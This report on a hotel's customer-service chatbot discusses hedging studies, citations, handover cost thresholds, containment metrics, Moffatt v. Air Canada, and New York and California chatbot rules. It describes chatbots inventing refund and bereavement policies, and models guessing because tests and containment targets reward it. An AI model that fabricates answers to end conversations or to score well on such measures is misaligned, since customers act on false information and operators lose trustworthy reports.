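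Models guess partly because of how developers test them. If a test rewards right answers and doesn't penalise wrong ones, a model can only gain by guessing. A hotel creates a similar incentive if it judges its assistant by the share of conversations handled without staff, because an invented answer may end the conversation while "I don't know" sends the guest to the front desk.

The firm's questions are not about hotels, so the manager should also run her own test. She could ask the assistant 50 questions that the hotel's documents don't answer, such as whether the sauna overlooks the lake (the hotel has no sauna), and count how many answers it invents.

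### Hedges that do not track errors

Models sometimes hedge without being asked, with phrases such as "I think" or "it might be", but these hedges are a poor guide to which answers are wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five openly available models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?"

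When the detail was missing, only about a third of the models' responses were requests for it or refusals to answer. The rest were answers, and 52% of those were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions included a stated assumption or a note that something was missing.

Across both versions, the models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. If the hotel's assistant did the same, it would hedge about 25 of its 100 wrong answers and 100 of its 900 right ones. Four out of five hedged answers would then be right, so a guest who rejected hedged answers would mostly be rejecting good information.

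Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. The five models were also not the leading ones. Still, the incomplete questions resemble what hotel guests type. If a guest with two bookings asks "Can I cancel it?", the assistant should ask which one she means, or at least begin, "If you mean your booking for 12 June...".

### How hedges change what users accept

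In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one group, some answers began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in another, some began with an impersonal hedge, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like".

People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of the AI's wrong answers. First-person hedges reduced this to 52% and impersonal ones to 60%, while all three groups accepted about 89–90% of the right answers. People without AI gave the wrong answer to the same questions 35% of the time, so even first-person hedges prevented less than half of the extra errors caused by the AI's wrong answers.

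The results look less encouraging for individual hedged answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge lowered acceptance of right answers from 95% to 83% and of wrong answers from 67% to 52%. That trade-off is reasonable when half the answers are wrong, as they were in the experiment. If the hotel hedged every answer and acceptance fell by the same amounts, guests would reject about 105 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones.

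First-person hedges worked better, but they also reduced willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal". Impersonal hedges caused no such drop in willingness.

Poelitz and colleagues separated the effect of hedging from the effect of hedging only when an answer warrants it. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read recorded conversations, usually without seeing the board, and decided whether to accept the AI's choice.

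| What the AI's message contained | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Original message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with a hedge on every wrong choice | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with a hedge whenever the model seemed unsure | 60% | 50% |

The third version was possible only because the researchers knew which choices were wrong. When people could see the board, they accepted 30% of the wrong choices, and the third version worked nearly as well.

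A real product would have to use something like the fourth version. The researchers had the model estimate how likely each piece was to be the right one, and they added a hedge if the probabilities were widely spread, roughly as if four pieces were equally likely. The hedges appeared on 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones, and people became much less willing to accept those 13. This version was clearly worse than perfect hedging at helping people tell right choices from wrong ones. It also looked worse than the description alone, though that difference could be due to chance.

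The model's stated uncertainty was a weak guide to whether it was right, because the model could be confidently wrong about similar pieces. When Poelitz and colleagues added look-alikes to the board, models made many more mistakes, but their stated uncertainty hardly rose. A model often shifted its confidence to the wrong piece instead of dividing it among the look-alikes. A hotel's assistant could have the same problem with two similar cancellation policies and confidently quote the one for a different room rate.

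The second row of the table is the most useful for the hotel, because precise wording helped people catch mistakes without making them reject correct choices. If the chatbot replies "Your Flexible Rate booking for 12 June is refundable until 10 June" instead of "Yes, you can get a refund", a guest who booked the Saver Rate can notice the mistake.

### Choosing how to show uncertainty

More detailed displays of uncertainty do not necessarily help. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

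Shading the words made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less checking outside the chatbot, perhaps because the scores made the answer seem already checked. No display reliably improved accuracy.

The way the shading was calculated may partly explain why it failed. A word's uncertainty was 1 minus the probability the model had given it, averaged over the pieces of the word. If a model splits its probability between "closes" and "shuts", the verb will therefore be shaded as uncertain even if the closing time is right. An invented time gets hardly any shading if it is a likely continuation of the sentence.

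Verbal hedges are easier to read, but small changes in wording can have large effects on reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's" and 92% when it began "I'm completely sure it's". The figure for "I'm pretty sure it's" was only 52%, although it means much the same as "fairly sure". The figures are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the smaller differences may not be real. The hotel should still pick two or three phrases and use them consistently.

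Microsoft's design guidance also suggests stating confidence as a number, as in "I am 60% confident that...", but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with real users. The 60% figure is accurate only if about 60 of every 100 answers given with that confidence are right. The manager can check this by marking a sample of those answers.

If the facts vary, a range may be better than a hedge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, gave 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended working hours and estimated their earnings. Some drivers saw only an average, while others also saw a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. The researchers expected the ranges to reduce trust by making errors more visible, but the ranges increased it. A guest may likewise trust "The taxi to the airport takes 25 to 40 minutes" more than "about 30 minutes", and the range also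 helps them decide when to leave.

For yes-or-no matters such as refunds, the hotel may not need the model's own uncertainty. It already knows that refund answers are less reliable, so it could add "Please check this with the front desk" to each one. To compare this with other signals, suppose guests accept 95% of unmarked answers and 10% of marked ones.

| Answers the hotel marks | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reliance errors |
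|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 855 | 95 | 140 |
| Those the model hedges unprompted | 25 | 100 | 770 | 74 | 204 |
| All refund answers | 70 | 30 | 830 | 36 | 106 |
| A signal that achieves the hotel's target | 88 | 53 | 810 | 20 | 110 |

The acceptance rates are invented, and real guests would not follow the marks so consistently. But the comparison shows that the target is demanding, since the signal would have to catch 88 of the 100 wrong answers while marking only 53 right ones. The model's own hedges fall far short of that and produce more errors than no marks at all. Marking by topic produces about as many total errors as the target, though guests would accept 16 more wrong answers than under the target. It costs almost nothing, but the manager would have to keep track of which topics the assistant gets wrong.

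### Sources and explanations

A source lets users check an answer, but it can also make the answer look reliable before they check it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. For some people, the citations were random links taken from other participants' questions.

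Citations raised users' trust in the chatbot's answers by 0.39 points. Users trusted answers with random citations 0.27 points less than answers with valid ones, but still slightly more than answers with none. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (about 10%). Checking meant moving the mouse over a link to see its address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations. Those who checked tended to give lower ratings in general, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues measured trust and did not compare right answers with wrong ones, so their experiment can't show whether citations led people to accept more false information.

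*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* does make that comparison. Its 308 participants answered factual questions with help from an AI whose answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
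| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased acceptance of right answers by about six points and reduced acceptance of wrong ones by ten.

If the same shifts occurred in the hotel's week after the incident, reliance errors would fall from 410 to about 344 with sources and about 316 with explanations. Explanations reduce errors more only because most of the hotel's answers are right. Guests would accept about five more wrong answers with explanations and ten fewer with sources. If the wrong answers concern refunds, the hotel should prefer sources.

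The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a person who opened one could discover that the AI was wrong. In comments afterwards, 45 participants said they had rejected an answer because it conflicted with its sources. However, people clicked on a source for only 22–28% of answers, and some were also suspicious of answers without sources. A link to the hotel's home page would make an answer look reliable without helping anyone check it. The assistant should link to the exact clause and quote it, so that guests who never click can at least read the rule. For example, it could write, "Saver Rate bookings are non-refundable (Cancellation policy, section 3)".

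Operators also shouldn't rely on users' own accounts of how much they check. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, people said they had used the linked pages for about 64–72% of answers, but they had clicked on a link for only 31–35%. Some may have counted reading the titles as using the pages.

### Prompting a check before a costly action

Most guests won't check unless asked, so the hotel can ask them just before they act. When a guest who has asked about refunds clicks "Cancel booking", the page could show: "You may lose €200. Your confirmation email gives the last date for a refund. Please check it before you continue." A stricter version would make the guest type that date before the button works.

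The stricter version is close to what researchers call cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they see or follow an AI's advice. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A hotel that chose the prompt its guests preferred might therefore pick the least effective one.

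Prompts also fail if people can't judge what they find. Lee and colleagues, who watched novices make charts with ChatGPT, point out that sources, uncertainty signals and cognitive forcing generally depend on users being able to evaluate the evidence or form their own opinion. Telling a guest to "think carefully" about a refund answer is useless if she has never seen the policy. Sending her back to the assistant for confirmation is worse, because it may repeat its mistake. The prompt has to direct her to an independent source that is easy to read, such as her booking record.

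To decide where prompts belong, the manager can weigh the expected loss against the trouble of checking. If a check reliably catches errors, it is worth making when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is what the guest would lose by acting on it and c is what the check costs her. For a refund answer with a 70% chance of being wrong and a €200 room, the expected loss is €140, which easily justifies a minute's reading. For a pool time with a 3% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 3% of a wasted walk downstairs.

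If guests saw a prompt after all 1,000 answers, nine in ten prompts would interrupt them over a correct answer. They would soon learn to click past the prompts, as people do with false alarms. If the prompt appeared only when guests were about to act on a refund answer, about seven in ten prompts would concern a wrong answer.

The manager can test the prompt by comparing guests who got a correct refund answer with guests who got a wrong one. A useful prompt stops most guests who got a wrong answer and lets nearly all the others go ahead. If it stops equal shares of both groups, it is working like a blanket warning, and the hotel would do better to show the refund terms from the guest's own booking next to the cancel button.

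## Handing over to a person

A guest who finds that her booking confirmation contradicts the assistant needs someone who can settle the matter. Sending her to that person before the assistant answered would often have cost the hotel less. The hotel has to decide when the assistant should stop and hand over to an employee, and make sure that the employee does more than repeat the same questions.

### When to answer and when to hand over

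Suppose that a wrong answer costs $40 if the guest believes it, and that a reply from an employee costs $6. Let p be the chance that the chatbot's answer is right. If guests believe everything, answering costs (1 − p) × 40 on average and handing over costs 6. The chatbot should answer only when

(1 − p) × 40 < 6, which means p > 1 − 6/40 = 0.85

However, guests accepted only 70% of the wrong answers in the week before the incident. If rejected answers cost nothing, the average cost of answering falls to (1 − p) × 0.7 × 40, and the threshold falls to 1 − 6/28, or about 0.79.

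This calculation slightly favours the chatbot, because a guest who rejects an answer usually still needs one. If everyone who rejects an answer goes to the front desk, at a cost of $6 each, and guests reject 20% of right answers, as they did that week, then a wrong answer costs $29.80 on average and a right one costs $1.20. The threshold then rises back to 0.83.

The cost of a mistake matters more than these refinements. If guests believe everything the chatbot says and a mistake would cost $200, the chatbot needs to be 97% sure before it answers. If a mistake would cost $5, an employee's reply costs more than the mistake, so the formula gives a negative threshold and the chatbot may as well always try.

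The hotel's assistant gets 30% of refund answers right and about 97% of the others, so it should hand refund questions to employees and answer the rest. Each week, having employees answer the 100 refund questions would cost $600, and the assistant's 30 remaining wrong answers would cost about $840, for a total of $1,440. If the assistant answered everything, guests would believe 70 wrong answers a week, which would cost $2,800. Sending all 1,000 questions to employees would cost $6,000.

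### What the rule assumes

The rule needs a usable estimate of p. A model's own estimate can be misleading, because models often assign high confidence to wrong answers. If a chatbot reports 90% confidence in answers that are right only 70% of the time, the rule lets it answer at an average cost of $12, twice the cost of an employee.

Accuracy measured by topic is safer. Gibson (2026), in *Customers are not forgiving of chatbots after a negative experience*, reports similar advice from Gartner analyst Eric Keller, who recommends starting with the kinds of problem that a chatbot has proved it can solve and adding others only once its performance is reliable. Measuring accuracy takes some work. If an employee marks 100 answers on a topic and finds 85 right, the true accuracy could easily be seven points higher or lower, so the manager still wouldn't know whether it was above the threshold.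 Marking 400 answers would halve that margin.

Employees also make mistakes. If they are wrong 5% of the time and guests believe them, handing over costs $8 instead of $6, and the threshold falls to 0.80.

The calculation should also include guests' waiting time, but this can distort the result. If a guest's wait costs her $3, an employee's reply costs $9 in total and the threshold is about 0.78. If a hotel cut its front desk staff, guests would wait longer, and the formula would then allow the chatbot to give more wrong answers. The manager should decide what wait is acceptable and use that figure rather than the actual wait.

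The share of wrong answers that guests believe causes a similar problem. After the incident it fell to 50%, which lowers the threshold to 0.70. The formula leaves out the harm of lost trust, so it would allow the chatbot more mistakes because guests believed it less. It is more prudent to keep the threshold at 0.85, the value if guests believed every wrong answer.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

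The rule also gives a different result if the hotel counts only its own losses. When the chatbot promises a refund by mistake and the hotel refuses to pay, the guest loses the price of the room and the hotel loses little, at least until the guest posts a review. Under the rule, the chatbot should then never hand over to a person. Courts can change this result by making the hotel pay.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) recounts that Jake Moffatt consulted the airline's chatbot after a grandmother died. According to the chatbot, Moffatt could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. No such policy existed, and the airline refused the claim. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity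 responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline liable.

The sum was small, about C$812 with interest and fees, but the reasoning matters more to other operators. Air Canada had pointed out that the chatbot linked to another page of its website, which gave the correct policy. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. A link to the cancellation policy therefore helps guests who read it, but it may not protect the hotel when a guest relies on the chatbot's wrong answer without reading the policy. The tribunal deals with small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, so the case only shows how a court might reason.

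In May 2025, the radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation case against OpenAI, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in a court in the US state of Georgia. ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against him in a reply to a journalist. He lost partly because the journalist had not believed the reply and ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could make mistakes. That reasoning would probably help a hotel much less, because a guest who asks a hotel's own assistant about the hotel's policy has far better reason to believe the answer than someone who asks a general chatbot about a stranger.

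Officials in New York City have since taken the same view as Rivers. In September 2026, three city agencies declared that a business remains responsible for a deceptive statement even if a chatbot generated it, according to Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026). The city has also sued CarGurus, a car-shopping website. Its accusations include a misleading AI chatbot, junk fees and false advertising, according to Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026). These allegations are better evidence of what the city will pursue than of what a court will accept.

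### Signs that need no estimate

Some situations call for an employee however sure the chatbot is of its answer.

| Trigger | What the software can look for | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a person | "Agent", "human", "front desk" | Hand over at once, without asking why |
| Repetition | The same question again after two attempts | Hand over instead of asking for a third wording |
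| Disputed money | "Charged twice", "you promised a refund" | Hand over to someone who can approve a payment |
| Distress | A deadline, repeated pleas, any mention of danger | Hand over ahead of routine questions |
| Abuse | An insult from the chatbot, or insults from the guest after a failed answer | Stop the chatbot and hand over |

A request for a person is the clearest sign that the chatbot should hand over. Ashley Beauchamp began asking DPD's chatbot for jokes and poems only after it would not put him through to anyone. When a user has to repeat a request, the hotel can allow the chatbot one failed attempt, because people in the first bank experiment did not lose significantly more general trust if the chatbot understood their second wording.

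Chatbots have done worst with disputes about money. According to Brinsa, New York City cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which customers who used a chatbot got 58% of returns and cancellations resolved, but only 17% of billing disputes. Language models have improved greatly since then and would probably interpret the complaint better, but a chatbot can't resolve a dispute if it has no power to reverse the charge.

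If the chatbot has insulted the guest, a person should write the apology. Swearing by the guest may mean little, since many people swear at chatbots, so the hotel would do better to wait for a second sign, such as a repeated question, before handing over.

These triggers do not have to be very precise. An unnecessary handover costs $6 and a missed one can cost $40, so handing over is worthwhile whenever the chance that the chatbot would otherwise mislead the guest is above 15%. A trigger would therefore save money even if five in six of its handovers were unnecessary.

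### Passing the guest on

Keller advises showing users a visible path to a person when the chatbot can't solve a problem with high confidence, and passing on what the chatbot has already learned. Its last message could be: "I can't settle this refund. I'm passing you to the front desk, with a copy of our conversation. The wait is about six minutes."

The employee needs to know what the guest wants and what she has tried. Above all, the employee needs the exact words of anything the chatbot promised, because otherwise they may contradict it without realising, and the guest will get conflicting answers from the same hotel. A language model can summarise the conversation, but it may leave out or invent a detail, so the employee should also get the full transcript. The employee should tell the guest that they are a person, because someone who has just argued with a chatbot has good reason to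 wonder whether they are still talking to one.

A handover fails if the employee has no more power than the chatbot. Brinsa describes a representative who takes the complaint but can't reverse the charge or reach anyone who can, so the company has "simply staffed the dead end". For example, the hotel could let front desk employees approve refunds up to the price of one night and name a manager to decide on larger ones within a day.

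Late at night there may be nobody to take over. The assistant can offer to take a message and say when someone will reply. If the guest has a deadline, the hotel should also suspend it. Otherwise, a guest who asks at 11 p.m. about a booking that stops being refundable at midnight would lose her money while waiting for an answer.

### Containment and resolution

Many companies judge a chatbot by its containment, the share of conversations that end without reaching an employee. In the week before the incident, 720 of the hotel's 1,000 guests accepted right answers, 70 believed wrong ones, and 210 rejected the assistant's answer. Suppose 110 of those 210 reached an employee and 100 gave up. Containment is then 89%, although only 72% of guests got a right answer from the assistant and accepted it.

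The measure counts the 100 guests who gave up and the 70 who left with false information as successes. It can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose the employees solve 90% of the problems that reach them. The hotel could add a clear "Talk to a person" button, which 80 of the guests who gave up would use, or remove the route to employees.

| | Now | With a clear button | With no route to a person |
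|---|---|---|---|
| Guests who reach an employee | 110 | 190 | 0 |
| Containment | 89% | 81% | 100% |
| Guests with a correct answer or a solved problem | 819 | 891 | 720 |

A manager with a containment target would choose the last column. Brinsa makes the same objection, that a dashboard doesn't show whether a customer's problem was solved or the customer gave up. He adds that the customers who give up tend to be short of time, such as someone trying to sort out a refund during a lunch break.

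Verified resolution is a better measure. An employee takes a random sample of conversations, including those that never reached staff, and checks whether the answer was right and whether the guest got what she needed, such as a refund that appears in the booking system. In a sample of 200 contained conversations from that week, the employee would expect to find about 162, give or take 11, in which the guest accepted a right answer. That is enough to show that 89% containment does not mean 89% of guests got help.

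Repeat contact is easier to measure because software can count it. If a guest contacts the hotel again within 72 hours, the first answer probably didn't settle the matter. The count has to cover chat, phone and email, or it will miss guests who abandon the chat and ring the front desk. It will also include some satisfied guests with a new question, so the hotel should match contacts by topic.

Repeat contact misses guests who have given up for good and those who believe an invented refund policy, who may not learn the truth until they cancel months later. For refunds, the hotel could follow a sample of bookings until the end of the stay. It should also track how long guests wait for an employee and how many leave the queue, because otherwise a handover that nobody answers would look like a good one.

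### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. Sundaram (2026), in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*, reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based. It would cover systems in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating, including old telephone menus as well as language models.

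According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a business would commit a deceptive trade practice if it did not make clear from the outset that customers were talking to a machine. As Brinsa describes the rule, a business would also break it if it promised customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably sent people through irrelevant menus, or if it repeatedly gave them wrong information. A chatbot that kept inventing refund policies could therefore put the hotel in breach, even if it was polite and quick.

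The draft does not flatly require a human on demand. If a business offers no route to a person, the city presumes that it is breaking the rule, and the business has to show otherwise. The expected route is a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can choose among seven alternatives:

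- the hours when employees are available
- a phone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a callback, with a stated time for the reply

A hotel whose front desk closes at midnight could comply by taking messages. The wording is flexible, but it also allows some weak alternatives, such as a contact form with a two-week wait for a reply.

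Businesses would also have to compile figures at least once a year, including the number of automated interactions resolved without a transfer to a person and the number involving a customer who had used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second figure is a useful check on the first. Chatbots Behaving Badly, the website where Brinsa's article appears, notes that the required logs would show whether a customer reached a person, joined a queue or received an alternative, but not whether anyone then corrected the charge or returned the call. The hotel's own records should include that.

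The fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. Violators would also owe restitution to the people they harmed. Restitution could cost a large company more than the fines, since one invented policy can mislead thousands of customers. Under the draft, relying on a technology is also no defence to a violation of any law or rule the department enforces, which would extend the principle in *Moffatt* well beyond chatbots.

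The rule is not yet in force. The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November and is taking comments until 18 December 2026. Samuel Levine, the department's commissioner, told reporters that the start date would depend on the number of comments, and that companies would then get a transition period. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) explains that the city needs a rule because the department can't currently act against an "unconscionable" practice without first completing a lengthy rulemaking. A bill introduced on 12 November would let it move faster, and the mayor also backs the POWER Act, which would let consumers sue businesses directly.

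Levine argued that companies had used technology to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and that AI was likely to make this worse. The city relied on research by the advocacy group Protect Borrowers and a centre at Columbia Law School (Protect Borrowers, *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses*, 2026). Businesses have focused more on cost. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer, expects companies to keep automating but to need more workforce planning and save less money (Davy, *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has objected to a separate set of AI bills before the City Council because their definitions of terms such as "chatbot" are, in its view, broad enough to catch routine customer service tools (Tomkowitz, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, 2026).

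### California's law and European rules

California's governor signed a law on customer service chatbots three weeks before the city administration described its proposal as the first of its kind in the country. AB 1609 requires large businesses to try in good faith to connect customers who ask for a person within 15 minutes, or to arrange an appointment, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026) adds that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and that the appointment can be up to one business day later. California Legislature's *AB 1609, Zbur. Customer service chatbots* (2026) also forbids these businesses to present a chatbot as a human.

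California's AB 1609 would apply to far fewer companies than New York's proposal. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)*, an analysis written before the last amendments, puts the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. A single hotel would fall below that threshold, but a large chain might not. Only public prosecutors could enforce the bill, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for later ones.

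The main dispute was over the time limit. GovTech reports that the bill's author first wanted five minutes and that lobbyists at one point asked for an hour. Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* objected to the five-minute version because demand varies and companies use chatbots partly to handle the peaks. This is a fair objection for a hotel on the first day of the school holidays, for example, and the longer limit and the appointment option partly address it. The critique also noted that the bill did not require companies to log their response times, which would make violations hard to prove. New York's yearly figures would partly make up for this.

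CalChamber (2026), which represents businesses in California, warned of high operating costs, possibly worse service and higher prices. The hotel's numbers partly support this, since the clear button would add 80 employee replies a week, at a cost of $480. But it would also solve 72 more guests' problems, at less than $7 each. Service could get worse if employees hurry one customer to reach the next in time, and a technology lobby group raised a similar worry about pressure on agents. A company that measures only the speed of its handovers would encourage employees to hurry. In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer service chatbots* (2026), the Business Software Alliance made the narrower complaint that the bill would also cover services sold to other businesses.

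European Union law gives consumers a right to human help in a few sectors. Under Directive 2023/2673, which applies from 19 June 2026, consumers buying financial services at a distance can ask for human help before they sign a contract if the seller uses online tools such as chatbots. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Neither law gives a hotel guest the right to take a refund dispute to an employee.

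### Whether a handover restores trust

In Gartner's 2026 survey, 87% of customers said that access to a human agent was essential when a company used generative AI for customer service. About half of the same customers would have accepted a chatbot in their latest contact, so not all of the 87% want to speak to a person every time. They may value knowing that they can reach a person if the chatbot can't help.

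Gartner surveyed what people want, so its results can't show how a handover affects trust. Field evidence on that is scarce, and the nearest experimental results are not very encouraging. In the second bank experiment, trust dipped when the chatbot promised that an employee would look into an unknown transaction. In Crolic and colleagues' research, angry customers also gave low ratings when the chatbot left their problem to an employee. But the employee didn't appear and solve the problem in either case, and that is the step most likely to restore trust.

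A handover could also restore trust in the hotel without restoring it in the assistant. After an employee sorts out a refund in three minutes, the guest may think well of the hotel and ring the front desk directly next time. That is appropriate reliance if she has another question about refunds, but the call is unnecessary if she has a question about breakfast that the assistant could answer. A survey with questions only about "our service" would not distinguish trust in the hotel from trust in the assistant.

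Guests may direct their frustration at the employee instead, particularly after several useless answers. An operator could test this by randomly assigning half of its customers to be offered an employee after the first failed answer and the other half after the third, with the same employees serving both groups. It would then compare how many problems the employees solved, how angry customers' first messages to them were, and how many customers used the chatbot again for a question it answers well. The operator would need about 340 customers in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between reuse rates of 27% and 37%. Most hotel guests return too rarely for this test, but a bank or a phone company could run it within a few months.

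## Repairing trust after a failure

An employee who takes over from the assistant has to answer for what it told the guest, and so does the assistant if it stays in the chat. Their reply can acknowledge the mistake, correct it, explain it and offer a remedy. The hotel also has to stop the faulty behaviour, find the cause, tell everyone affected, put right the decisions they made because of it, and test the assistant before restarting it, though the guest may never see this work. An apology takes much less work than any of these steps, and it can raise trust by itself.

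### Acknowledging and explaining the mistake

People seem to prefer a machine that acknowledges its mistakes. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, 54 people solved six shape puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. After a failure, the robot continued without comment, apologised because "something might have gone wrong", or apologised and named the mistake. People rated it as more trustworthy and intelligent when it acknowledged a failure, even vaguely, especially if it had misplaced a piece or failed to pick one up.

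Often the only sign of a chatbot's mistake is a user's objection, and the user may be wrong. Suppose guests dispute 5% of the hotel assistant's 900 right answers and 30% of its 100 wrong ones. That makes 45 disputes about right answers and 30 about wrong ones, so an assistant that apologised every time would retract a right answer in 60% of disputes. It should look up the policy before it apologises.

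Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, tested which kind of apology people prefer. Their 162 participants read conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, a user objected, and the chatbot apologised and gave a better answer. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory one also gave the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one began "I'm so sorry" and described how the mistake might affect people. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the one they preferred.

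| Mistake | Order of preference | Statistically clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong time for a reservation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All three |
| Stereotyped career advice for a woman | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic beat both of the others |
| Invented citation | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

Just over half of the people who chose an explanatory apology said they appreciated the explanation. This type of apology worked less well for the career advice, where the chatbot explained that its assumption matched stereotypes in its training data. Some participants thought the chatbot was excusing sexism or blaming the data.

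After inventing a citation, the chatbot admitted that it produced answers from patterns without checking them, then offered another citation. Anyone who believed this explanation had reason to doubt the new citation too, which may be why no apology clearly did better than the others. In the reservation case, the chatbot explained that it had overlooked a time zone, so Alice knew what to check next time.

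These results show what people like to read. Every conversation ended with a successful correction and a satisfied Alice. Ashktorab and colleagues did not test whether participants would accept the chatbot's next answer, though participants said they would be more willing to trust it after the chatbot gave the wrong time than after it gave stereotyped advice or invented a citation. Every version included an apology, so the experiment can't show how much an apology adds to a plain correction.

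People who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose empathic apologies, while those who didn't were more likely to choose rote ones. Of the people who chose a rote apology, 61% liked that it was short and direct. A hotel assistant usually doesn't know which kind of apology a guest prefers, so one sentence of regret and one of explanation is a sensible default.

Researchers disagree about whether the machine should accept the blame. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, AI agents that took the blame and apologised sincerely seemed more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment with a navigation robot in which blaming external factors repaired trust best. An operator should give the true cause whichever explanation people prefer. If it doesn't know the cause yet, it can say so.

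### When the chatbot corrects itself

Sen and Lee (2026) examined whether it matters who corrects a chatbot's false statement in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*. They recruited 120 people to talk to Drew, a chatbot that made small talk about food and daily life. During a conversation about health, Drew told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, a third of the participants received a correction from Drew, a third from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, and a third from a web page. The reported statistics cover 102 people.

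| Who made the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Fall in belief in the false statement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

Corrections from Drew, Dr. Kerry and the web page were about equally effective at changing people's minds, but Drew kept more credibility when it made the correction itself. Some people corrected by Dr. Kerry or the web page reinterpreted Drew's earlier friendliness. One wrote that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

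Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoids damage to credibility. However, they measured Drew's credibility only at the end, so they can't show whether it fell during the experiment in any group. The experiment also included only one mistake and one correction.

People with a stronger social connection to Drew changed their belief more, but only when Drew made the correction. The connection did not explain why Drew kept more credibility. Among people who received Drew's correction, those who had told Drew more about themselves changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38, or about 15% of the variation). The paper also reports that four measures of the relationship together explained 82.5% of the variation, but that figure appears to come from a regression without an intercept, which can greatly inflate it.

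If a hotel's assistant has given a guest false information, it should correct itself in the chat while she is still there. If she has left, the hotel should email her at once, since a correction from another source is just as effective at changing the false belief. Waiting for her to return would protect the assistant's reputation but leave her misinformed for longer.

### Repeated failures, promises and moral failures

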